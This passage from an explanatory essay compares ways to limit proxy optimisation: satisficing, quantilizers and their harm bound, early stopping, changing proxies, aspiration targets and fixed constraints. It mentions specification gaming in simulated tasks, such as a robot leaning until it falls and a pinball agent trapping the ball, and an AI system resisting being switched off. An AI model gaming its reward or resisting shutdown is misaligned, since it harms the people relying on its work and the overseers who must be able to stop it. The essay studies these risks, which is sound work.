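Satisficing helps when true value falls at very high scores. In Garrabrant's circle, true value is highest at a score of about 2.1 and drops to zero at the maximum score of 3. An agent that takes the first point that scores at least 2 gets a true value of about 1.4 on average, whether it could have examined a thousand points or a billion. A maximiser that examines a billion points gets a true value close to zero.

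When the proxy is good, accepting the first option that meets a threshold sacrifices value. In the first version of the toy model of charity evaluation, an evaluator that funds the first programme with an estimate of at least 150 lives looks at about 11 programmes and saves 161 lives on average, whereas choosing the best of 1,000 would save about 290.

Satisficing can also fail to limit optimisation, because it allows every option above the threshold, including the most extreme. If the town council decides that a clinic score of 9 is enough, it can spend 81 million on clinics, but it can also spend all 100 million and close the schools. An agent that wants to be as sure as possible of reaching the threshold may even prefer the extreme option. For example, a hospital manager who has to keep waiting times in the emergency department below four hours, and who can't predict how many patients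 will come, is most likely to meet the target if she moves every nurse there.

Marks (2013) shows in *The Satisficer's Curse* that an agent which accepts any uncertain prospect whose estimated value exceeds a positive threshold will also overvalue what it accepts, because the threshold selects for overestimates. He considers this problem more general than the optimizer's curse, since it doesn't require comparing options. A firm with only one project to consider will still be disappointed on average if it goes ahead only when the estimate is high enough.

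The satisficer's curse can be severe when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose half the programmes in the toy model are grounded and half are speculative, and an evaluator funds the first programme estimated to save at least 200 lives. It will fund a speculative programme 83% of the time. On average, it will expect to save about 309 lives and actually save about 86. Shrinking the estimates first would correct this, but only if the evaluator knows how noisy they are.

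### Choosing at random from the top

A satisficer's result depends on which options it happens to look at. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that controls this. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser will cause one if that is the most profitable plan it can find.

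Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a baseline distribution of plans that people trust, such as the plans human traders normally come up with. It ranks these plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share *q*. With *q* = 0.1, for example, it picks from the top tenth. With *q* = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to plans in the baseline.

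The rule puts a ceiling on expected harm, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the argument. Let *D(a)* be the chance that the baseline produces plan *a*, and *Q(a)* the chance that the quantilizer chooses it. Plans outside the top share have no chance. The plans inside it made up a share *q* of the baseline and now make up everything, so each becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before. Therefore, for every plan,

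*Q(a)* ≤ *D(a)*/*q*

Let *h(a)* be the harm that plan *a* does and the proxy doesn't count, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h(a)* and adding up over all plans gives

Σ *Q(a)h(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D(a)h(a)*

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the baseline's. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the baseline, however bad the proxy is. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful plans are in the top tenth.

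Suppose one human trading plan in 10,000 causes a crash that costs other people $1 billion, so the baseline's expected harm is $100,000 per plan. Suppose also that the plans' profits follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million.

| Share *q* | Average profit | Highest possible chance of a crash | Highest possible expected harm | Profit minus harm, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
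| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.1m | −$0.1m |
| 0.5 | $0.80m | 1 in 5,000 | $0.2m | $0.60m |
| 0.2 | $1.40m | 1 in 2,000 | $0.5m | $0.90m |
| 0.1 | $1.75m | 1 in 1,000 | $1m | $0.75m |
| 0.01 | $2.67m | 1 in 100 | $10m | −$7.3m |

Profit grows slowly as *q* falls, while the upper bound on harm grows in proportion to 1/*q*, so fairly mild selection gives the best guarantee. According to *When to use quantilization*, no other rule gives a better guarantee than quantilization when the proxy can overrate plans but never underrates them.

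The drawback is that a quantilizer is unlikely to find anything the baseline rarely produces. If only one plan in a million is excellent, *q* must be about one in a million to find it reliably, and the harm could then be up to a million times the baseline's.

The bound is also useless if the baseline is dangerous. If one human trading plan in ten would cause a crash, and these are also the most profitable plans, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses only among them and causes a crash every time. Anyone relying on the bound needs to know that the baseline is much safer than this, and it is hard to estimate how often rare disasters happen.

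The limit can fail if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Suppose a crash takes three unusual steps, and human traders take each one independently 1% of the time, so they cause a crash once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can raise the chance of each step to 10%, and the chance of a crash to one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the baseline rate, instead of the intended maximum of ten times. Quantilizing the whole plan at once avoids this, but then the baseline has to consist of whole plans.

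The proof also assumes that the uncounted effects are never good. Suppose half the plans in the baseline have an uncounted benefit of 1,000 and the other half an uncounted harm of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful plans make up the top half by score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 does 1,000 units of harm every time. Carey shows that if uncounted effects have no limit in either direction, imitating the baseline is the only rule with any guarantee. If uncounted harms are limited but uncounted benefits aren't, either imitating or maximising gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

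Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people doing them. In one, a robot had to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. A maximiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball game, the agent could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of recordings also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These included pinball, even though it was the only task the guarantee applied to. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the top tenth of 380 recorded pinball games is only 38.

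More capable systems would need a way to learn a trusted baseline and stay within it. A researcher replying to comments on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Stopping before the turn

Early stopping limits how far the agent optimises the proxy, instead of which options it may choose. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for the geometric setting in which the true reward and the proxy each point in a fixed direction. The rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two.

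An agent raises the proxy at the fastest possible rate until it reaches a limit on what it can do. At each limit it has to turn, and the proxy then rises more slowly per unit of distance. The rule is to stop as soon as this rate falls below sin θ times the fastest rate. At that point the agent is moving so far off the proxy's direction that some true reward within angle θ of the proxy would start to fall.

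The earlier example, with a budget of 3 and a true value of *x* + 3*y*, shows how the rule works. Once the budget runs out, the proxy rises at only 32% of its original rate. If θ is 45°, its sine is 0.71, so the agent stops when the budget runs out. If θ is 10°, its sine is 0.17, so the agent continues to the end. The table gives the true value the agent reaches with each of two proxies.

| Proxy | Real angle to true value | True value if θ is set at 45° | True value if θ is set at 10° |
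|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + *y* | 45° | 5 | 3 |
| *x* + 2*y* | 8° | 7 | 9 |

With the first proxy, the cautious setting stops true value falling from 5 to 3. With the second, the same setting loses 2 units, because true value would have kept rising. The agent can't tell from the proxy score which case it is in, so θ is its only protection.

In the simulations, the rule prevented a decline every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the task. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. Setting θ too high only makes the agent stop too soon, but setting it too low can make the agent do as badly as one with no stopping rule. The researchers suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy, or by asking experts to judge a sample of outcomes. An agent could also use the rule to decide when to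 ask for more information about true value, which would often be better than stopping for good.

Neth proposes a looser version, which he calls "chill optimization". The agent builds the best proxy it can and optimises it while things seem to be getting better. When things seem to be getting worse, it stops, looks for a better proxy and starts again. The agent needs only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, not an angle or a measure of true value. However, it may never reach the best state, and it may do some harm before it stops.

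The main difficulty is noticing the problem in time. Suppose the university department from the first example starts at 10 papers a year, raises that number by five each year, and can judge the worth of its papers only after three years.

| Year | Papers | Total worth | Latest worth the department knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 89 | Not yet known |
| 3 | 25 | 112 | 89 (year 0) |
| 4 | 30 | 110 | 102 (year 1) |
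| 6 | 40 | 89 | 112 (year 3) |
| 7 | 45 | 67 | 110 (year 4) |

The department sees the first sign of trouble in year 7, when the papers from year 4 prove to be worth slightly less than those from year 3, at 110 rather than 112. It could easily dismiss so small a drop as chance, and by then it is already producing less of value than when it started.

Neth adds that true value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and an agent that blames its proxy will then stop something that was helping. An institution may have legal reasons to keep optimising after noticing a decline. When the optimiser is an AI system, somebody has to be able to switch it off.

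### Replacing the proxy, or using several

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, in their model, an agent can reach the best state by changing its proxy as it goes, rather than stopping for good. At each point, the proxy should cover the features where extra resources would add the most and the least true value, and the agent has to keep everything else constant.

In the invented version of the website, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The designers could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises true value from 16 to 18. They could then trade well-being for engagement in the same way, which raises it to 20, the highest possible. Maximising revenue and engagement without changing the proxy would have lowered true value to 14.14.

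Neth objects that this method requires knowledge that is missing, which is why the agent used a proxy in the first place. To find the right features, the designers have to know how much true value each one would add, and they have to measure well-being to keep it constant. He also objects that the result relies on compactness, which excludes any true value with a floor.

Neth still thinks it is right to replace a proxy when it stops working. Critics often accuse people of moving the goalposts when they invent a new test of intelligence each time an AI system passes the old one. He argues that changing the test can be reasonable if the old one was only ever a proxy.

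An agent can require a good score on several proxies at once, instead of using them one after the other. This is stricter than averaging them, because a very high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Suppose a worthless project has a 5% chance of passing each of three tests, and the tests make independent mistakes. It will pass all three only once in 8,000 times. But a good project with an 80% chance of passing each test will pass all three only 51% of the time, so the agent rejects about half of its good projects.

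If the tests make the same mistakes, the worthless project may pass all three almost as often as it passes one. As Neth points out, a set of proxies can still leave out whatever nobody can measure.

### Aiming at a target

A satisficer has a minimum level for the proxy but no maximum. Some AI researchers work on *aspiration-based* designs, in which the agent aims for a particular level of the proxy and counts both overshooting and falling short as misses.

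The ceiling removes one weakness of satisficing. If the council wants a clinic score of at least 7, it may still spend everything on clinics. If it aims for a score between 7 and 8, it has to spend between 49 and 64 million on them. As long as it doesn't waste the rest of the money, true value is then at least 14, out of a maximum of 14.14.

With this method, the agent gives up any gain above its target, even when the proxy is accurate and further gains would be easy. The agent also needs a sensible target. In a second town, where schools matter three times as much, the best score for clinics is about 3.2, so a target of 7 to 8 would do real harm.

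Many different plans can reach the same target, and some of them may be extreme. An agent that aims for an average score of 60 could have a 60% chance of picking an option that scores 40 and a 40% chance of picking one that scores 90, or it could combine a small chance of a million with a large chance of zero. A factory can make exactly the number of nails it aimed for and still poison a river. The agent therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the plans that hit the target, such as preferring the one that changes least. If it instead tries to be as certain as possible of hitting the target, it is maximising again.

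### Limits that no score can override

An agent can also maximise among only the options that fixed rules allow. A council might decide that schools always get at least 20 million, and a charity might decide never to mislead its donors, however much money doing so would raise.

Constraints of this kind raise the minimum level of something the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness did no damage if both started at 2, because, as he puts it, "the lower bound rescues us". People can also set such a bound deliberately. If the council guarantees schools 20 million and then maximises its clinic score, it spends 80 million on clinics and gets 95% of the attainable value, compared with 71% if it guarantees schools nothing. Any guarantee between 20 and 80 million would achieve at least 95%, so the council can choose a good one without knowing exactly what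 schools are worth, as long as it knows they are worth a good deal.

An absolute rule also forbids the rare exception that would do good, such as spending the schools' 20 million on clinics during an epidemic.

A maximiser will usually go as far as a constraint allows, like the salesman who never lied, so it matters a great deal whether the constraint protects the right thing. A minimum school budget, for example, protects spending, which is only a proxy for what children learn. Constraints also protect only what somebody thought to list, so forbidding tricks one by one would not have stopped the energy-grid agent.

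Rules that limit risk are also subject to the satisficer's curse. Almost every plan has some chance of ending in disaster, so a usable rule has to allow a small chance, such as one in a million. But the agent has to estimate that chance. If it searches many plans for the most profitable one that passes, it will tend to find a plan whose risk it has underestimated.

### The case for pushing hard

All these methods give up gains that can be enormous. Suppose the cost-effectiveness of charities varies as much as the DCP2 estimates do. A donor who stops at the first programme in the top tenth will typically find one estimated at about 44 times the median, while the highest estimate among 100 programmes will be roughly 320 times the median. If the estimates are accurate, stopping early gives up about six-sevenths of the good the money could have done.

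Noise weakens this argument less than one might expect. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of five, the first donor's programme is likely to be worth about 7 times the median and the second donor's about 19 times. The second donor, who optimised harder, will be far more disappointed but will still have done nearly three times as much good.

The defender can also say that choosing how hard to optimise is itself an optimisation. Somebody has to set the threshold, the share *q*, the angle θ, the target or the floor, and will presumably want the setting that gives the best results. An agent that knew enough to choose that setting could instead correct its estimates and maximise those.

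This is right in principle. An agent that fully understood its own errors would have no use for these rules. But choosing a setting for one of these rules usually involves much less optimisation than choosing a plan. Someone who picks the best-looking of five equally good settings will overestimate it by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, compared with about 4.9 for the best-looking of a million equally good plans. People can also choose a setting before they know which tempting plan it will rule out, and learn whether it works by using it for many decisions.

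A rough setting of *q* is often good enough, too. In the trading example, any *q* between 0.1 and 0.3 guarantees at least $0.75 million, compared with a best possible guarantee of about $0.9 million. But these guarantees depend on knowing how much harm the baseline does. If human traders really caused ten crashes in 10,000 plans instead of one, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could do $10 million of expected harm for a profit of $1.75 million, and no value of *q* would guarantee a gain.

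### When each side is right

Whether to optimise further depends on how likely the proxy is to be a bad guide at the next step, whether the agent can undo that step, and how soon it would notice a decline. In an invented example, one more step adds 1 unit of value a year for ten years if the proxy is still a good guide. If it isn't, the step removes 5 units a year until the agent reverses it, or for all ten years if the agent can't.

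| Chance that the proxy misleads | Agent notices after | Can the agent undo the step? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 year | Yes | +7 |
| 20% | 10 years | Yes | −2 |
| 20% | 1 year | No | −2 |
| 5% | 1 year | No | +7 |

If the proxy misleads one time in five, the step is worth taking only if the agent can both notice the damage quickly and undo it. With a much better proxy, even an irreversible step can be worth taking, unless the possible loss is far larger than the possible gain. If a mistake meant losing 1,000 units instead of 50, a 5% chance of making it would be far too high.

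What counts here is the proxy's accuracy at the scores the agent is about to reach, not its record at ordinary ones.

The case for hard optimisation is strong for a funder of bed nets. Several trials support the estimates, and the funder can check malaria rates and send the money elsewhere next year, so looking hard for the best programme does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake. The case for restraint is strongest where someone trusts a new measure, acts on a large scale and can't reverse the decision. A council that closes its last schools can't simply reopen them when it sees the results, because the teachers will have moved away and some children will have missed years of lessons.

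Optimising hard can weaken an agent's ability to notice problems and to stop. A department that promotes people for their paper counts may end up with nobody who can recognise good research, and an AI system that resists being switched off makes a reversible decision irreversible. An agent that optimises hard because it can always stop should therefore protect both abilities, and fixed constraints seem well suited to that. For example, a council could let officials raise the clinic score as much as they like, as long as they never close the last school or dismiss the inspectors who report on it.
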